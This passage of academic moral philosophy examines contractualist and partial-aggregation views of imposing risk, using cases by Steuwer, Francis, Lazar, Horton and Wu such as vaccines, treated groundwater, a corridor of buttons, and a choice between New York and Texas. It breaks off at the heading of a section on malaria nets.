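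The view differs from both its rivals in the vaccine cases. The table gives the strongest claim against each vaccine when the alternative is Vaccine 1, which leaves every child with a paralysed leg.

| How the vaccine fails | Frick | Steuwer | Ex post view |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1,000 known children with a certain genotype | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| In the same children, but the test results are lost | None | 8 | 8 |
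| By pure chance, one time in a thousand | None | None | Almost 8 |

In the middle row, Steuwer agrees with the ex post view because those children are already doomed. In the last row, he agrees with Frick because any child might still escape.

One of his arguments, which also underlies the president's speeches, is that contractualists owe a justification to each separate person. By the same reasoning, a commander who sends his pilots on ordinary missions can't apologize to anyone in particular.

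Some philosophers would object that there is already a truth about who will die, even if chance will decide it. The commander could then address his apology to particular men. Steuwer gives what seems a good reply, that there could be such a truth only if the commander actually sends the pilots. If he doesn't, there is usually no fact about who would have died. Whether the mission was justifiable would then depend on whether he chose it, which doesn't help someone who is still deciding.

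Steuwer also appeals to fairness. John Broome observes that someone who misses out on a scarce good has a stronger complaint if she never had a chance of getting it. If a lottery gives the prize to whoever has the earliest birthday, the result is settled in advance, even if nobody knows the birthdays. With a truly chancy lottery, we can tell the losers that they could have won. Steuwer extends Broome's point to burdens, such as being drafted to fight in Vietnam. Even Otsuka, who doubts that truly chancy lotteries exist, thinks they would be fairer if we could hold them.

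But this shows only that a luckless victim has a weaker complaint than a doomed one. Steuwer needs a much bigger reduction, one that makes the strength of the luckless victim's complaint proportional to her risk. Suikkanen's way of adding objections to risks and harms draws the same distinction without that reduction. If death is a loss of 10 and w is again the weight of objections to risk, a doomed child's objection is 10 + 10w, and a luckless child who had a one in a thousand risk has an objection of 10 + 0.01w. The doomed child's objection is stronger, but the luckless child's is still serious.

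### Consent that doesn't depend on ignorance

Steuwer's best argument is about what people would agree to. Frick's case for Vaccine 2 relies on the agreement of every child's guardian, so it is open to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's objection that the guardians don't know enough. Steuwer thinks this objection works only in some cases.

Suppose the vaccine fails because of a gene. A guardian who knew all the present facts about a child with that gene would refuse the vaccine, because it would certainly kill the child. Across a million children, 1,000 such guardians would refuse. In the real case they agree only because they don't know these facts, so Steuwer gives their agreement no weight. Now suppose the vaccine fails by pure chance. Even a guardian who knew every present fact would accept a one in a thousand risk of death to save the child's leg, and so would every other child's guardian. Steuwer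 considers this consent untainted by ignorance, and he thinks Frick's argument succeeds here.

This explains why the same argument can seem convincing when applied to random side effects and suspicious when applied to lost test results. It also avoids the awkward implication of Frick's view that we have a reason not to find out which children have the gene.

Steuwer's argument doesn't fully answer Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, because what they call full information includes the outcome of any chance process. If a truly random process decided whether Adam or Bill kept his excellent sight, each boy's guardian could know every present fact and still prefer the risky medicine. Teresa would still know that one boy would end up much worse off than the other. The argument is stronger for independent risks, which Steuwer stresses, because one child's good luck then doesn't require another's bad luck.

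### Whether there are any real chances

If the laws of physics fix everything in advance, including whom the ball will hit and which pilots the enemy will shoot down, then every victim seems doomed. Steuwer's view would then give the same verdicts as an ex post view wherever someone was going to be harmed, and he would lose his defence of ordinary risks.

Steuwer answers that whether something is a matter of chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. In one of his examples, a coin lands heads if someone flips it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons, tails if the force is very slightly greater, and heads again if it is slightly greater still. Nobody can choose a force that precisely, so people can only choose to flip the coin, which leaves the result open. Steuwer thinks the relevant chances are those at the level of people and their actions, because morality is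 supposed to guide our choices. Even at that level, the result is no longer a matter of chance once the coin has landed.

He also points out that sciences such as genetics and meteorology have probabilistic laws, which explain events. For example, the laws of statistical mechanics help explain why ice melts in water. Our ignorance couldn't explain that, so he concludes that these probabilities must be more than a measure of what we don't know.

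This is a reasonable defence of chance in coin flips and traffic accidents. It lets Steuwer treat Jeb, the farmer under the flight path, as unlucky and allow the planes to fly. The defence is harder to apply to genes. If we may describe the world only in terms of people and objects like coins, a hidden stretch of DNA looks like a microscopic detail we must ignore, and the Californian with the genetic predisposition is not doomed after all. But if we may include DNA, we need a reason to exclude the other molecular details that will determine whether a supposedly random mutation occurs.

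Steuwer could say that we can act on genes, for example by testing people and treating them differently. But then whether someone is doomed would depend on which tests are available. A child with a fatal gene would have been luckless before genetic testing existed and doomed afterwards, though the child would be no different. That comes close to Frick's idea that claims depend on whom we can identify, which Steuwer was trying to avoid.

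### When nobody knows how the vaccine kills

Even if real chances exist, it may seem strange that they matter so much. Two vaccines might each kill one child in a thousand, one through a gene and the other through a random mutation. Every parent would accept either vaccine to save a child's leg, and the expected number of families losing a child is the same. Steuwer would permit only the vaccine that kills through a random mutation.

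He accepts this and says that the mechanism matters because it determines whether we doom anyone. That is consistent, but hard to explain to the parents. He criticises ex post theorists for forbidding risks that everyone has reason to accept beforehand, but in the genetic case he has to forbid such a risk himself. He can tell the parents that their agreement depends on ignorance. A parent might reply that she has to decide on the evidence she has, and that her child's chances look the same to her either way.

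We often don't know the mechanism. Steuwer says we usually have some evidence about whether a case is more like a genetic predisposition or a random mutation, and that this evidence should influence what we do, but he doesn't say how to weigh it. Suppose 1,000 children carry a suspicious gene, and the risky vaccine will fail either in exactly those children or in one child in a thousand by chance. Compared with Vaccine 1, a carrier loses 8 if the gene is to blame and can expect to gain 1.99 if it isn't. The other children gain about 2 either way. If we average over the two possibilities, the carriers' claims against the risky vaccine become the strongest once we are more than about 40 percent confident that the gene is to blame. A ministry that was 39 percent confident should then use the risky vaccine, while one that was 41 percent confident should give a million children Vaccine 1, even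 though each of them would lose the use of a leg.

The main problem with averaging is that it discounts a carrier's claim because of our ignorance. The exact tipping point matters less, since any method has one. If the gene really is to blame, a carrier is already certain to die from the vaccine, and her claim is weaker only because we haven't confirmed the cause. Steuwer rejected Frick's view for allowing this kind of discount. But if he doesn't discount her claim at all, the slightest suspicion of a fatal gene would rule out the vaccine, and researchers can rarely exclude such a gene when a vaccine is new.

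## Groundwater treated by state or by county

Steuwer has to accept that whether a vaccine is permissible can depend on how it kills. He thinks the ex post view makes permissibility depend on something that matters even less, which is the level of government that makes the decision. In his Water case, a toxic pollutant has reached the groundwater all over California, and every Californian will lose their right little finger unless someone neutralises the pollutant. Scientists have a chemical that would do this, but it gives each person a one in forty million risk of death. As in Guns, these risks are truly chancy and independent. Each county has its own water system, so the state could decide for everybody or leave the choice to the counties.

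If n people drink the treated water, the chance that at least one of them dies is 1 − (1 − 1/40,000,000)ⁿ. Suppose dying is a loss of 1,000 and losing a little finger is a loss of 20. Anyone the chemical kills would otherwise have lost only the finger, so her net loss is 980.

| Who decides | Number of people | Chance of at least one death | Strongest ex post claim against the chemical | Strongest ex post claim against doing nothing |
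|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state | 40 million | 63% | about 619 | 20 |
| Santa Barbara County | 450,000 | 1.1% | about 11 | 20 |

The ex post view therefore forbids the state to use the chemical but allows Santa Barbara to use it. If California consisted of 89 districts of this size, they could all go ahead, and everybody would drink the treated water that the state wasn't allowed to supply. The chance of a death somewhere in California would still be 63 percent. (Some real counties are too big for this. Los Angeles County has over ten million people, so the chance of a death there is about 22 percent, and Steuwer asks us to imagine that smaller authorities decide.)

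The conflict arises if a finger is valued anywhere between about 11 and 387, not only at 20. With smaller districts, it also arises at lower values.

The 288 doctors and the hospital in the vaccine case raised the same problem. Steuwer makes it clearer by asking who would be wronged. Suppose Maria, who lives in Santa Barbara, drinks the water and dies. On the ex post view, she has a serious complaint if the state made the decision but none if her county did, although her risk was the same either way. The view therefore implies that combining groups in which nobody has a complaint can produce a group in which somebody does.

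An ex post theorist might say that the state knew somebody would probably die, while the county could be fairly sure that none of its residents would. That is true, but county officials can also calculate the risk for the whole state. If they know that all the other counties are using the chemical, it is hard to see why they should ignore that risk.

### Judging principles instead of decisions

Contractualism seems to avoid this problem, because it judges acts by the principles that permit them. A principle that lets Santa Barbara use the chemical also lets every other county use it. If they all follow the principle, the chance of a death is 63 percent, and the strongest claim against the principle is 619. So neither the state nor the counties may use the chemical.

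This makes the verdicts consistent, but forty million people lose a finger to prevent one expected death. It also makes the verdict depend on how many people the principle covers. Suppose only Santa Barbara's water is polluted. The strongest claim against treating it is 11, so the county may go ahead. If the pollutant then turns up in a second county of the same size with a separate water system, the strongest claim against the principle rises to nearly 22, and neither county may use the chemical. Maria then loses her finger because of what is in other people's water, which is no better than losing it because the state made the decision.

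The theorist also has to say how general the principle is. With these figures, a principle that permits a one in forty million risk of death to save a finger is acceptable only if it never applies to more than about 825,000 people. There is no obvious reason to stop counting at California's border or at the end of the year. A principle about small risks in general would apply so often that somebody would be practically certain to die, so Ashford's objection about air travel would apply again. If we word the principle so narrowly that it covers only one county's decision, we are back to judging single decisions.

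One could instead consider each person separately. Only Maria has a claim against giving Maria the chemical, and her expected loss is tiny compared with losing a finger. The same is true of everyone else, so using the chemical is permissible. On this approach, the ex post view agrees with the ex ante view whenever we can divide a policy into separate choices about each person. The ex post view can still imply that the roulette wheel over California is impermissible, because a single spin endangers everyone at once.

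This seems the best option for an ex post theorist who mainly objects to the wheel. But whether we can divide a policy may depend on how the water is supplied. If all Californians drank from one reservoir, the state would have to treat everyone's water or no one's, and the chemical would be forbidden again, even though each person's risk would still be independent of everyone else's.

The problem remains even if we settle who should decide, because the ex post view ranks the state's own options in a circle. Suppose the state is in charge and can treat as many of the 89 districts as it likes. Treating one district is better than treating none, since the strongest claim in favor is 20 and the strongest against is 11. For the same reason, treating two is better than treating one, and so on up to 89. But treating none is better than treating all 89, because the strongest claim against treating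 them all is 619.

### One person's risks added up over time

The ex ante view does not have this problem with Water. Each Californian stands to lose a finger, a loss of 20, while her expected loss from the chemical is about 0.00002. These figures do not depend on her neighbors or her government.

But grouping matters for the ex ante view when the same person bears many risks for the sake of different people. Suppose Carl lives beside a road that drivers use to deliver painkillers to people with headaches. Each trip has a one in ten million chance of killing him, so his claim against it is 0.0001. If a day-long headache is a loss of 0.01, the patient's claim is a hundred times stronger and the driver may go. If there are ten million trips, each for a different patient, each is permissible, but Carl has a 63 percent chance of being killed by one of them.

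If we judge all the trips together as one policy, Carl's claim is 632 and no patient's claim is more than 0.01, so the policy is wrong. This is a better answer, but by the same reasoning any policy of more than about a hundred trips is wrong, even though a hundred trips add only one in a hundred thousand to Carl's risk of death. Frick's Decomposition Test doesn't help, because every trip passes it.

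An ex ante theorist could compare whole lives on both sides, as with Jeb and the airline passengers. This helps if the patients keep getting headaches and would lose a great deal over the years, but not if each needs a driver only once.

So the ex post view's verdicts depend on how many people we consider together, while the ex ante view's depend on how many of one person's risks we consider together. The ex ante theorist has an easier task, since a life is a less arbitrary unit than a county. But she still has to explain why millions of people who each want a small favour may not take turns endangering Carl.

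### A death, five million risks and five million headaches

Joe Horton argued in "Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk" (2017) that we should give up minimising the strongest complaint, because it has implausible results whether we measure complaints ex ante or ex post. An older argument for aggregation shows how a theorist can get into this position. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, defends the claim that enough headaches can outweigh a death. The argument combines two judgments that most people would accept:

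1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one in a million risk of dying.
2. It is better that five million people each run that risk than that they each have a moderate headache for a day.

It follows that one death is better than five million headaches. A non-aggregative theorist has to reject this conclusion, so she has to either reject one of the judgments or deny that we can combine them.

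On the ex ante view, the person who would certainly die has a claim of 1,000 and each of the five million has a claim of 0.001, so we should save the one and impose the risks, which will kill about five people. The ex ante theorist therefore rejects the first judgment, but she can accept the second, because a headache is worse for each person than the risk.

An ex post theorist can accept the first judgment, provided she counts the second and later victims as well as the first. But there is a 99.3 percent chance that the five million risks will kill somebody, so the strongest ex post claim against imposing them is 993, compared with 0.01 for a headache. She therefore has to let all five million people have headaches, even if every one of them would rather take the risk. Both theorists avoid Norcross's conclusion, but each has to deny something that seems obvious.

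Steuwer would presumably accept the ex ante result, just as he accepts letting ten roulette balls fall on California.

### A corridor with a billion buttons

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, makes a related argument against partial aggregation. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, restates it with slightly simpler cases, given here with a billion in place of Wu's "zillion":

- **One headache:** You can cure a stranger's headache by snapping your fingers, but there is a one in a billion chance that this will kill someone else.
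- **A billion headaches:** A billion people on your left have headaches, and there are another billion people on your right. If you snap your fingers, you will cure all the headaches and kill one random person on the right.
- **The corridor:** You have to walk down a corridor with a billion rooms on each side. Everyone on the left has a headache. At each pair of rooms, you can press a button that cures the person on the left and gives the person on the right one of the billion tickets in a lottery. At the end, someone draws a ticket and kills whoever holds it. If nobody has that ticket, nobody dies.

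Most of us think you should cure the one headache, just as we think it is fine to drive to a pharmacy to get someone aspirin. Partial aggregationists think you must not cure the billion headaches at the cost of a life. But pressing any one button in the corridor seems morally just like curing the one headache, so you may press each of them. If you press them all, you cure a billion people and kill one, as if you had snapped your fingers in the second case. So it seems you may cure the billion headaches at the cost of a life after all.

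The argument also works against a strict ex post theorist. The claim against pressing a single button is 0.000001, far less than a headache, while the claim against pressing all of them is 1,000. Reibetanz Moreau's version of the view avoids the argument in Water, as it did in the vaccine case, because a death is never certain, but it can't avoid it here because pressing every button makes a death certain.

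The ex ante view again avoids the problem by permitting what other people find implausible. Even in the second case, you may kill one person on the right at random to cure the headaches, because each person there has an expected loss of only 0.000001. Steuwer's view also permits this if the draw is truly a matter of chance. But if the winning number was drawn before you entered the corridor and each room has its own number, one particular person will die if you press every button, so his view forbids pressing them all. He then has to explain why it is wrong to press any one button, when the chance that it is that person's is only one in a billion.

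A planner might press only some of the buttons. On the averaging version of the ex post view, the strongest claim against pressing k buttons is k × 0.000001, which reaches 0.01 when k is 10,000. On this view, the planner should therefore cure 10,000 people and leave the other 999,990,000 with their headaches. But the next patient can object that curing her adds no more risk than curing the first patient did.

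### The same problem without risk

Wu argues that partial aggregationists face this difficulty even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose they think that twenty lost arms outweigh one death and twenty lost fingers outweigh one lost arm, but no number of lost fingers outweighs a death. You know you will face three choices about six islands, each with different inhabitants.

| Day | You can save | Or you can save | Partial aggregationists save |
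|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives (island A) | 40 arms (island D) | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms (island B) | 1,600 fingers (island E) | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers (island C) | 1 life (island F) | 1 life |

By Wednesday evening you have saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. The opposite choices would have saved twice as many of each.

Someone who refuses to aggregate at all doesn't have this problem. She saves the two lives on Monday, the 80 arms on Tuesday and the one life on Wednesday. If she satisfies the more serious claim each day, the largest claim she satisfies overall is at least as large as the largest she doesn't, so considering the days together can't reverse the result as long as each person is affected only once. Wu is right that partial aggregation causes problems even without risk. But for a strictly non-aggregative ex post theorist, the problems in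 Water and in the corridor do come from risk, because the chance that there will be at least one victim grows with the number of people.

### Looking at one choice or at the whole series

According to Wu, Horton's argument needs three assumptions: that a choice in a series is morally like the same choice on its own, that a series of permissible choices is permissible, and that if a series is permissible, one may also choose its combined outcome in a single choice. Each seems reasonable, but together they conflict with many ordinary judgments. Suppose you can't rank tea and coffee, even when one of them comes with a dollar. On Monday you may choose tea over coffee plus a dollar, and on Tuesday you may choose coffee over tea plus a dollar. But in a single choice, it would be silly to choose the two drinks over the same two drinks plus two dollars.

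Wu also argues that you might have to suffer one more second of great pain to spare a hundred strangers an hour of it, but you wouldn't have to suffer for decades if you faced this choice often enough. (Wu's figure of 20,000 choices comes to about five and a half hours, not five and a half decades, but a longer series would make the point.)

Wu traces the conflict to two ways of thinking about choices over time. On the Immediate Perspective, you consider only what the present choice will affect, including your later options. On the Planning Perspective, you compare whole series of choices by their outcomes and follow a series that leads to one of the best outcomes. Partial aggregationists can adopt either perspective but not both at once, and Horton's argument relies on both.

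Horton objects to both the Immediate Perspective and the Planning Perspective. Suppose that on Monday you could also save islands A, B and C all at once, or D, E and F all at once. On the Immediate Perspective, you should save A, B and C if you have this extra option, but D, E and F one by one if you don't, though it hardly seems important that you have to choose on three separate days. Suppose instead that you have a weak heart and may not live until Tuesday. On the Planning Perspective, you should save the 40 arms on Monday if you are going to die that night, but the two lives if you aren't. It seems absurd that your health should decide who gets rescued.

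Wu replies that each objection relies on the perspective it doesn't attack, so we should choose one perspective, and the objections may then lose their force. This is a fair logical point, but it doesn't make either result easier to accept. Wu also says that other theories require a choice of perspective too and are just "lucky" that both perspectives lead to the same verdicts. A utilitarian might reasonably call that an advantage of her theory. The discussion has continued since *Aggregation and Reductio*. In 2024 Kowalczyk published a further puzzle that doesn't depend on whether it is rational to be averse to risk; PhilArchive lists it among the citations of Horton's article. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, which answers a separate argument Horton made in 2018, accepts that combining groups can reverse which side should win but denies that this is devastating.

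Wu suggests that the separateness of persons might tell us which perspective to use. In the tea and coffee case, the same person lives with the results of both choices, so she can weigh them together. On the islands, each choice affects different people, so perhaps we should consider each choice by itself. This would also explain why we want to add up Carl's risks.

The suggestion helps less with Water. Each Californian drinks from only one county's supply, so the Immediate Perspective permits every county to use the chemical. It also permits the state to treat the counties one after another, but not all at once. Under the Planning Perspective, the state would have to consider the whole programme, but Santa Barbara makes only one decision and does not control what the other counties do. An ex post theorist could require all the counties to decide as if they were a single planner, but she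 would then have to justify Maria's loss of a finger by appeal to a plan that nobody has made.

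## A small risk to eight million people against certain death for a hundred

Partial aggregationists also have to decide whether they may add up very small risks of very serious harms. Francis tests this with a case in which a disaster has a one in ten thousand chance of killing all eight million people in New York, and a hundred Texans are certain to die without your help. You know everyone's name, and you can either remove the risk to New York or save the Texans.

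Removing the risk saves 800 people on average, so a utilitarian would protect New York. But 9,999 times out of 10,000, the New Yorkers would have survived anyway, and protecting them would let a hundred people die without saving anyone. Governments face a similar choice when they divide money between treating patients now and preparing for a pandemic that may never come.

### Which claims may be added up

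Francis starts from Alex Voorhoeve's Aggregate Relevant Claims View, the best-known form of partial aggregation. It has four parts:

1. People have claims against being harmed, and a claim is as strong as the harm is large.
2. Claims compete when we can't satisfy all of them.
3. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it. Otherwise we ignore it.
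4. We should add up the relevant claims on each side and satisfy the larger total.

Voorhoeve also has a test for what counts as strong enough. As Lazar explains it, we ask what the person with the weaker claim would have to do if the choice were hers. If she could either avoid a headache or save a stranger's life, she would have to save the stranger, so headaches are irrelevant to a death. She wouldn't have to give up her legs to save the stranger, so lost legs are relevant, and enough of them can outweigh a death.

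We can't use this view to decide the New York case until we add something about risk. A New Yorker's claim depends on how much she would lose if we didn't help her, and we don't know whether she would lose her life or nothing. All eight million people have claims as strong as a Texan's if the disaster is coming, and none of them has a claim if it isn't.

### Why both usual views save the Texans

Suppose again that death is a loss of 1,000. On the ex ante view, each New Yorker's claim is 0.1 and each Texan's is 1,000. Someone who could save a stranger from certain death by accepting a one in ten thousand risk of her own death would plausibly have to do it, so we ignore all eight million New Yorkers' claims as irrelevant and save the Texans.

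Most ex post theorists have to agree because, as in Gas, either everyone at risk is harmed or no one is. The worst-off New Yorker's claim is therefore also only 0.1.

Otsuka suggested to Francis that even someone who never aggregates might defend a general policy of saving the greater expected number, because it could be in everyone's interest beforehand. That may be a good reason for a government to adopt the policy early, but it is harder to use it to justify the policy to a hundred Texans who already know they are the ones who will die.

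### One ticket or ninety-nine million

Francis rejects both usual views, ex ante and ex post. He objects to the ex ante view by citing the lottery that kills 800 New Yorkers while we save Ted. Against the ex post view, he develops his point that Bill's risk stays the same when other people join him.

Imagine a lottery with 100 million tickets that kills whoever holds the winning one. In the fair version, 99 million people have been forced to take one ticket each. In the unfair version, Ted has all 99 million of those tickets. Either way, there is a 99 percent chance of a death, and if you stop the lottery, 99 million other people will each break a finger. An ex post theorist should treat the two versions alike. She can't let Ted face almost certain death to save people's fingers, so she must stop the fair lottery too. She therefore has to regard the broken fingers as irrelevant in both.

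Suppose Bill is the only player and has one ticket. His risk of death is one in a hundred million, which is surely too small to make the broken fingers irrelevant. Francis then applies his Individualist Restriction on Claims, under which the strength and relevance of a claim can't depend on how many equally strong claims it competes with, or on whether we could satisfy other people's claims along with it. Nobody in the fair lottery has a stronger claim than Bill. So if the fingers are relevant when Bill plays alone, they are also relevant when 99 million people play.

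The ex post theorist can consistently reject the restriction. But Francis asks what she would then say to a utilitarian who thinks that many headaches together make up a stronger claim than one person's life. It would be awkward for her to reply that nobody suffers all the headaches, because she also says that Bill's danger makes fingers irrelevant only when enough other people share it. Francis's challenge is fair, though there may be some other reason not to add up headaches.

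### Three kinds of strength

The restriction also gives Francis an argument for protecting New York:

1. We should save the 800 lottery victims instead of Ted, because the New Yorkers' claims against a small risk of death are relevant to his claim.
2. By the restriction, each of these claims would still be relevant if only one New Yorker faced the risk.
3. For the same reason, they are still relevant if all the New Yorkers will live or die together.
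4. So a claim against even a small risk of death is always relevant to a claim against certain death.

An ex post theorist will object to the first step. She agrees that we should save the 800, but her reason is that 800 people are certain to die, and that reason doesn't apply when the whole city will probably be fine. The argument should therefore persuade people who accept the restriction and also want to save the 800, but it gives others less reason to change their minds.

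Francis still has to explain how a small risk of death can be strong enough to count against a Texan's life but too weak to make a broken finger irrelevant. He says the word "strength" has been used for three different things. A claim's aggregative strength is what it adds to the total if it is relevant. Its relevance-retaining strength is its ability to stay relevant against strong claims. Its irrelevance-making strength is its ability to make weaker claims irrelevant.

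Voorhoeve's view uses the same figure for all three kinds of strength. Francis uses a person's expected loss for aggregative and irrelevance-making strength, but the worst loss she might suffer for relevance-retaining strength. He calls this the Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance View. If a broken finger is a loss of 1, the figures are as follows.

| Claim against | Aggregative strength | Relevance-retaining strength | Irrelevance-making strength |
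|---|---|---|---|
| Certain death (a Texan) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A one in ten thousand risk of death (a New Yorker) | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| A one in a hundred million risk of death (Bill) | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 0.00001 |
| A broken finger | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each New Yorker might lose 1,000, which is as much as a Texan will lose, so her claim is relevant. Eight million claims of 0.1 add up to 800,000, while the Texans' claims add up to 100,000. We should therefore protect New York.

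In the unfair lottery, Ted's claim has an irrelevance-making strength of 990, so the broken fingers are irrelevant and we should stop the lottery. In the fair lottery, no player's claim is strong enough to make the broken fingers irrelevant. The claims to avoid broken fingers have a total strength of 99 million, compared with 990 for all the players' claims, so we should let the lottery go ahead.

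Francis's view also permits Frick's Vaccine 2, since no child has an ex ante claim against it. Some philosophers think that almost everything we do eventually leads to somebody's death through a long chain of accidents. If they're right, an ex post theorist might have to treat every moderate benefit as irrelevant, which would paralyse us. Francis's view has the advantage of avoiding this, because these accidents hardly matter when they make little difference to any particular person's prospects.

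### Migraines against an unknown death

Francis accepts that his view has an unwelcome result. Suppose we can either stop someone from killing one of forty million Californians at random or spare thirty million Texans a migraine, a loss of 0.05 each. On his view, no Californian's claim is strong enough to make the migraines irrelevant. The migraines add up to a loss of 1.5 million, so we should prevent them and let the Californian die.

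Horton thinks a partial aggregationist can't say this. He argues that it would be bizarre to save a known person rather than prevent any number of migraines, yet let an unknown person die to prevent them. Francis answers that a known victim has a powerful complaint about being abandoned, whereas no single Californian does. He adds that one Californian's tiny risk couldn't make the migraines irrelevant, so by the restriction forty million such risks can't either.

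He also gives the real example of screens in the backs of airline seats, which account for roughly 0.003 to 0.01 percent of the world economy. By one estimate, air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making the screens kills between 100 and 330 people a year. Francis thinks it is far from obvious that we should stop making them. But if the factories leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy, the case for stopping would seem much stronger.

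The example shows that people react differently to the two kinds of death. It is less clear that they would stand by their reaction to the pollution, since few passengers have thought that the screens kill anyone.

There is a further difficulty. Suppose the lottery will kill two Californians, and Ted will otherwise die for certain. On Francis's view, we should:

- save the two Californians rather than Ted, because 2,000 is more than 1,000;
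- prevent the migraines rather than save the two Californians;
- save Ted rather than prevent the migraines.

These preferences form a cycle. If all three options are available, Ted's claim makes the migraines irrelevant, so we should save the two Californians. If Ted then recovers by himself, we should switch to preventing the migraines and let the two Californians die, even though we weren't going to save Ted anyway. Francis can point out that partial aggregation produces cycles even without risk, but this one depends on his treating known and unknown victims as equals in one comparison but not in another.

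### Whose assessment of the risk counts

Francis's other main objection is that the verdict can depend on how we describe people, a problem that Mahtani raised for ex ante Pareto. Suppose a virus will kill Superman and seriously harm everybody else in his city, though not quite seriously enough for their claims to be relevant to a certain death. You know that Superman is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne. If we go by legal names, the two men each have an even chance of dying, so the other harms are relevant, but if we go by "Superman", one person is certain to die, so the other harms are irrelevant.

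Francis proposes that when everybody has the same information, we should use descriptions that match each person's own assessment of the risk she faces. This follows from the idea that we respect separate people by looking at the situation through their eyes, one at a time. The proposal rules out descriptions like "whoever will lose most", because none of the lottery players thinks she is 99 percent likely to die. It doesn't settle Superman's case, since he knows who he is, and Francis leaves such cases open.

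His solution does cover Rüger's opaque boxes, where you and the hostages are equally ignorant, and it implies that you should let the villain shoot at the last one. Anyone who found this result unacceptable in Frick's view will find it just as unacceptable here.

### Very small risks as tie-breakers

Steuwer's ambulance objection applies directly to Francis's rule. If calling an ambulance has a one in ten million chance of killing a pedestrian, the pedestrian's claim is relevant under that rule and adds 0.0001 to one side, which is enough to break a tie between two lives.

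Francis could add a cut-off and ignore any risk below, say, one in a million. But if the lottery that kills 800 people had a billion players, each player's risk would fall below the cut-off, and we would have to save Ted instead. So Francis has good reason to accept the tie-breaking. He thinks a claim is irrelevant only if it would be disrespectful to raise it against a stronger one, and it doesn't seem disrespectful to tell someone that saving her would have put a pedestrian in danger.

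A more serious problem is that nearly every misfortune might kill somebody. A person with a headache might miss a step and break her neck. Even if the chance is one in a trillion, the worst she might suffer is death, so her claim is relevant to certain death. Her claim is then added to the total at its full aggregative strength, even though most of that strength comes from the headache. If a headache is a loss of 0.01, slightly more than 100,000 headaches would outweigh a life, which is the result partial aggregationists want to avoid.

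The obvious repair is to divide her claim in two, treating the part based on the headache as irrelevant and counting only the part based on the risk of death. This seems to work, but it requires giving up the idea that each person has a single claim based on her overall prospects.

### What people would have to risk for each other

Lazar also favors protecting New York, but he rejects the restriction that Francis's argument depends on. He begins with what people must do to help others. Suppose terrorists are about to attack a subway station and an airport lounge, and each attack would kill 100 people on average. More people pass through the station, so each of them runs a smaller risk. Lazar thinks this difference hardly affects how much danger you would have to accept to stop an attack. But you wouldn't have to accept a 90 percent risk of death to prevent headaches, no matter how many. He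 concludes that we should compare one person's prospects with the harms that everyone on the other side might suffer.

Lazar holds that a person has a claim only if the relevant harms on the other side don't greatly outweigh what she stands to lose. In his preferred version, we also set aside a group's claims if those harms, discounted by their probability and added up, exceed what the group stands to lose. Once no claims are left, we maximise expected well-being.

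On Lazar's view, no New Yorker has a claim, because each would be required to accept a one in ten thousand risk of death to save a hundred people. The Texans may have claims, but we set those claims aside because 800 expected deaths in New York outweigh 100 in Texas. With no claims left, expected well-being decides the case and favours protecting the New Yorkers. Francis reaches the same verdict, but because the New Yorkers' claims win.

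Lazar argues against comparing people only one by one. Suppose we can either spare one person a headache or protect a billion people who each have a one in a billion risk of death. She would surely have to put up with the headache to prevent one expected death. But each risk is so small that, if we compare her with the others one at a time, it looks as if she wouldn't have to. Francis can still get the right answer, because he adds up the risks at the end and gets 1,000 against 0.01. So the example shows that the number of people must matter somewhere, but not that it must affect who has a claim.

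The two philosophers agree about unknown victims and trivial harms. If one person in a billion will die and nobody knows who, Lazar accepts that enough headaches could outweigh the death. He suggests that anyone who can't accept this should adopt an ex post view, and then explain why people may drive to the shops for popcorn even though, over many trips, such driving is bound to kill someone.

### A miner who may already be dead

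Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, argues that it is hard to build such an ex post view. In one case, Anne is trapped in a mine, and the money for her rescue could instead cure a great many sore throats. Partial aggregationists agree that we should save her if the rescue is certain to succeed. Steuwer then has an ex post theorist look at people's claims in each possible state of the world, and he tries three ways of deciding which claims are relevant.

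| Which claims are relevant | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare claims only within the same state | Anne is almost certainly alive | In the unlikely state where she is dead, nothing competes with the sore throats, so enough of them outweigh her life |
| Compare claims with the strongest in any state | Anne is almost certainly dead, and the money could relieve many people's chronic pain | We must try to rescue her, however small the chance |
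| Discount claims by probability, then compare across states | There is an even chance that one of 10,000 people on a sinking ship is still alive | Each person's claim is too weak to exclude small benefits to others, so enough of these outweigh the rescue |

The top row raises the same problem as the version of Jones's case in which the current might stop by itself. The bottom row is awkward for ex post theorists because they want to treat an unknown survivor like a known one.

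They could reply that it doesn't matter which person on the ship is alive. We could then treat the 10,000 possibilities as a single state in which someone needs rescuing. Steuwer objects that Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve used the example of Adam and Bill to argue that it doesn't matter who does badly, instead of assuming it from the start.

He adds that the reply fails when the possible victims would suffer different harms. Suppose each of ten people has a 5 percent chance of being the one we can save, and their claims range from 0.55 to 1. If we combine the possibilities by saying that someone will lose at least 0.55, the claim is 0.275 after we discount it by the 50 percent chance of saving someone. Steuwer supposes that a claim excludes another only if it is at least six times as strong. The competing benefits are worth 0.1 each, or 0.05 after the same discount, so the combined claim is too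 weak to exclude them. But a single known victim with a claim of 0.6 would exclude them, even though nine of the ten possible victims have at least that much at stake.

The ex post theorist could avoid this by averaging the ten claims instead of using the smallest. The average is 0.775, or about 0.39 after discounting, which is more than six times 0.05. She would then be measuring the claim of whoever is worst off again. Steuwer allows this, but she must then accept what that view implies when many people share the same fate, and in the New York case she will save the Texans.

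Steuwer thinks these problems strengthen the case for an ex ante view and cast doubt on Lazar's hybrid, because it has an ex post component. That seems too quick. If Anne has a 99 percent chance of being alive, anyone with a sore throat would have to put up with it for her sake, so on Lazar's view her claim stands. Francis's view gives sensible answers about Anne too. Her claim is 990 if she is almost certainly alive, enough to exclude the sore throats, and 0.001 if her chance is one in a million, too little to exclude the chronic pain. But on both views, we should abandon the ship if enough people could get a small benefit instead.

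### Malaria nets and future generations

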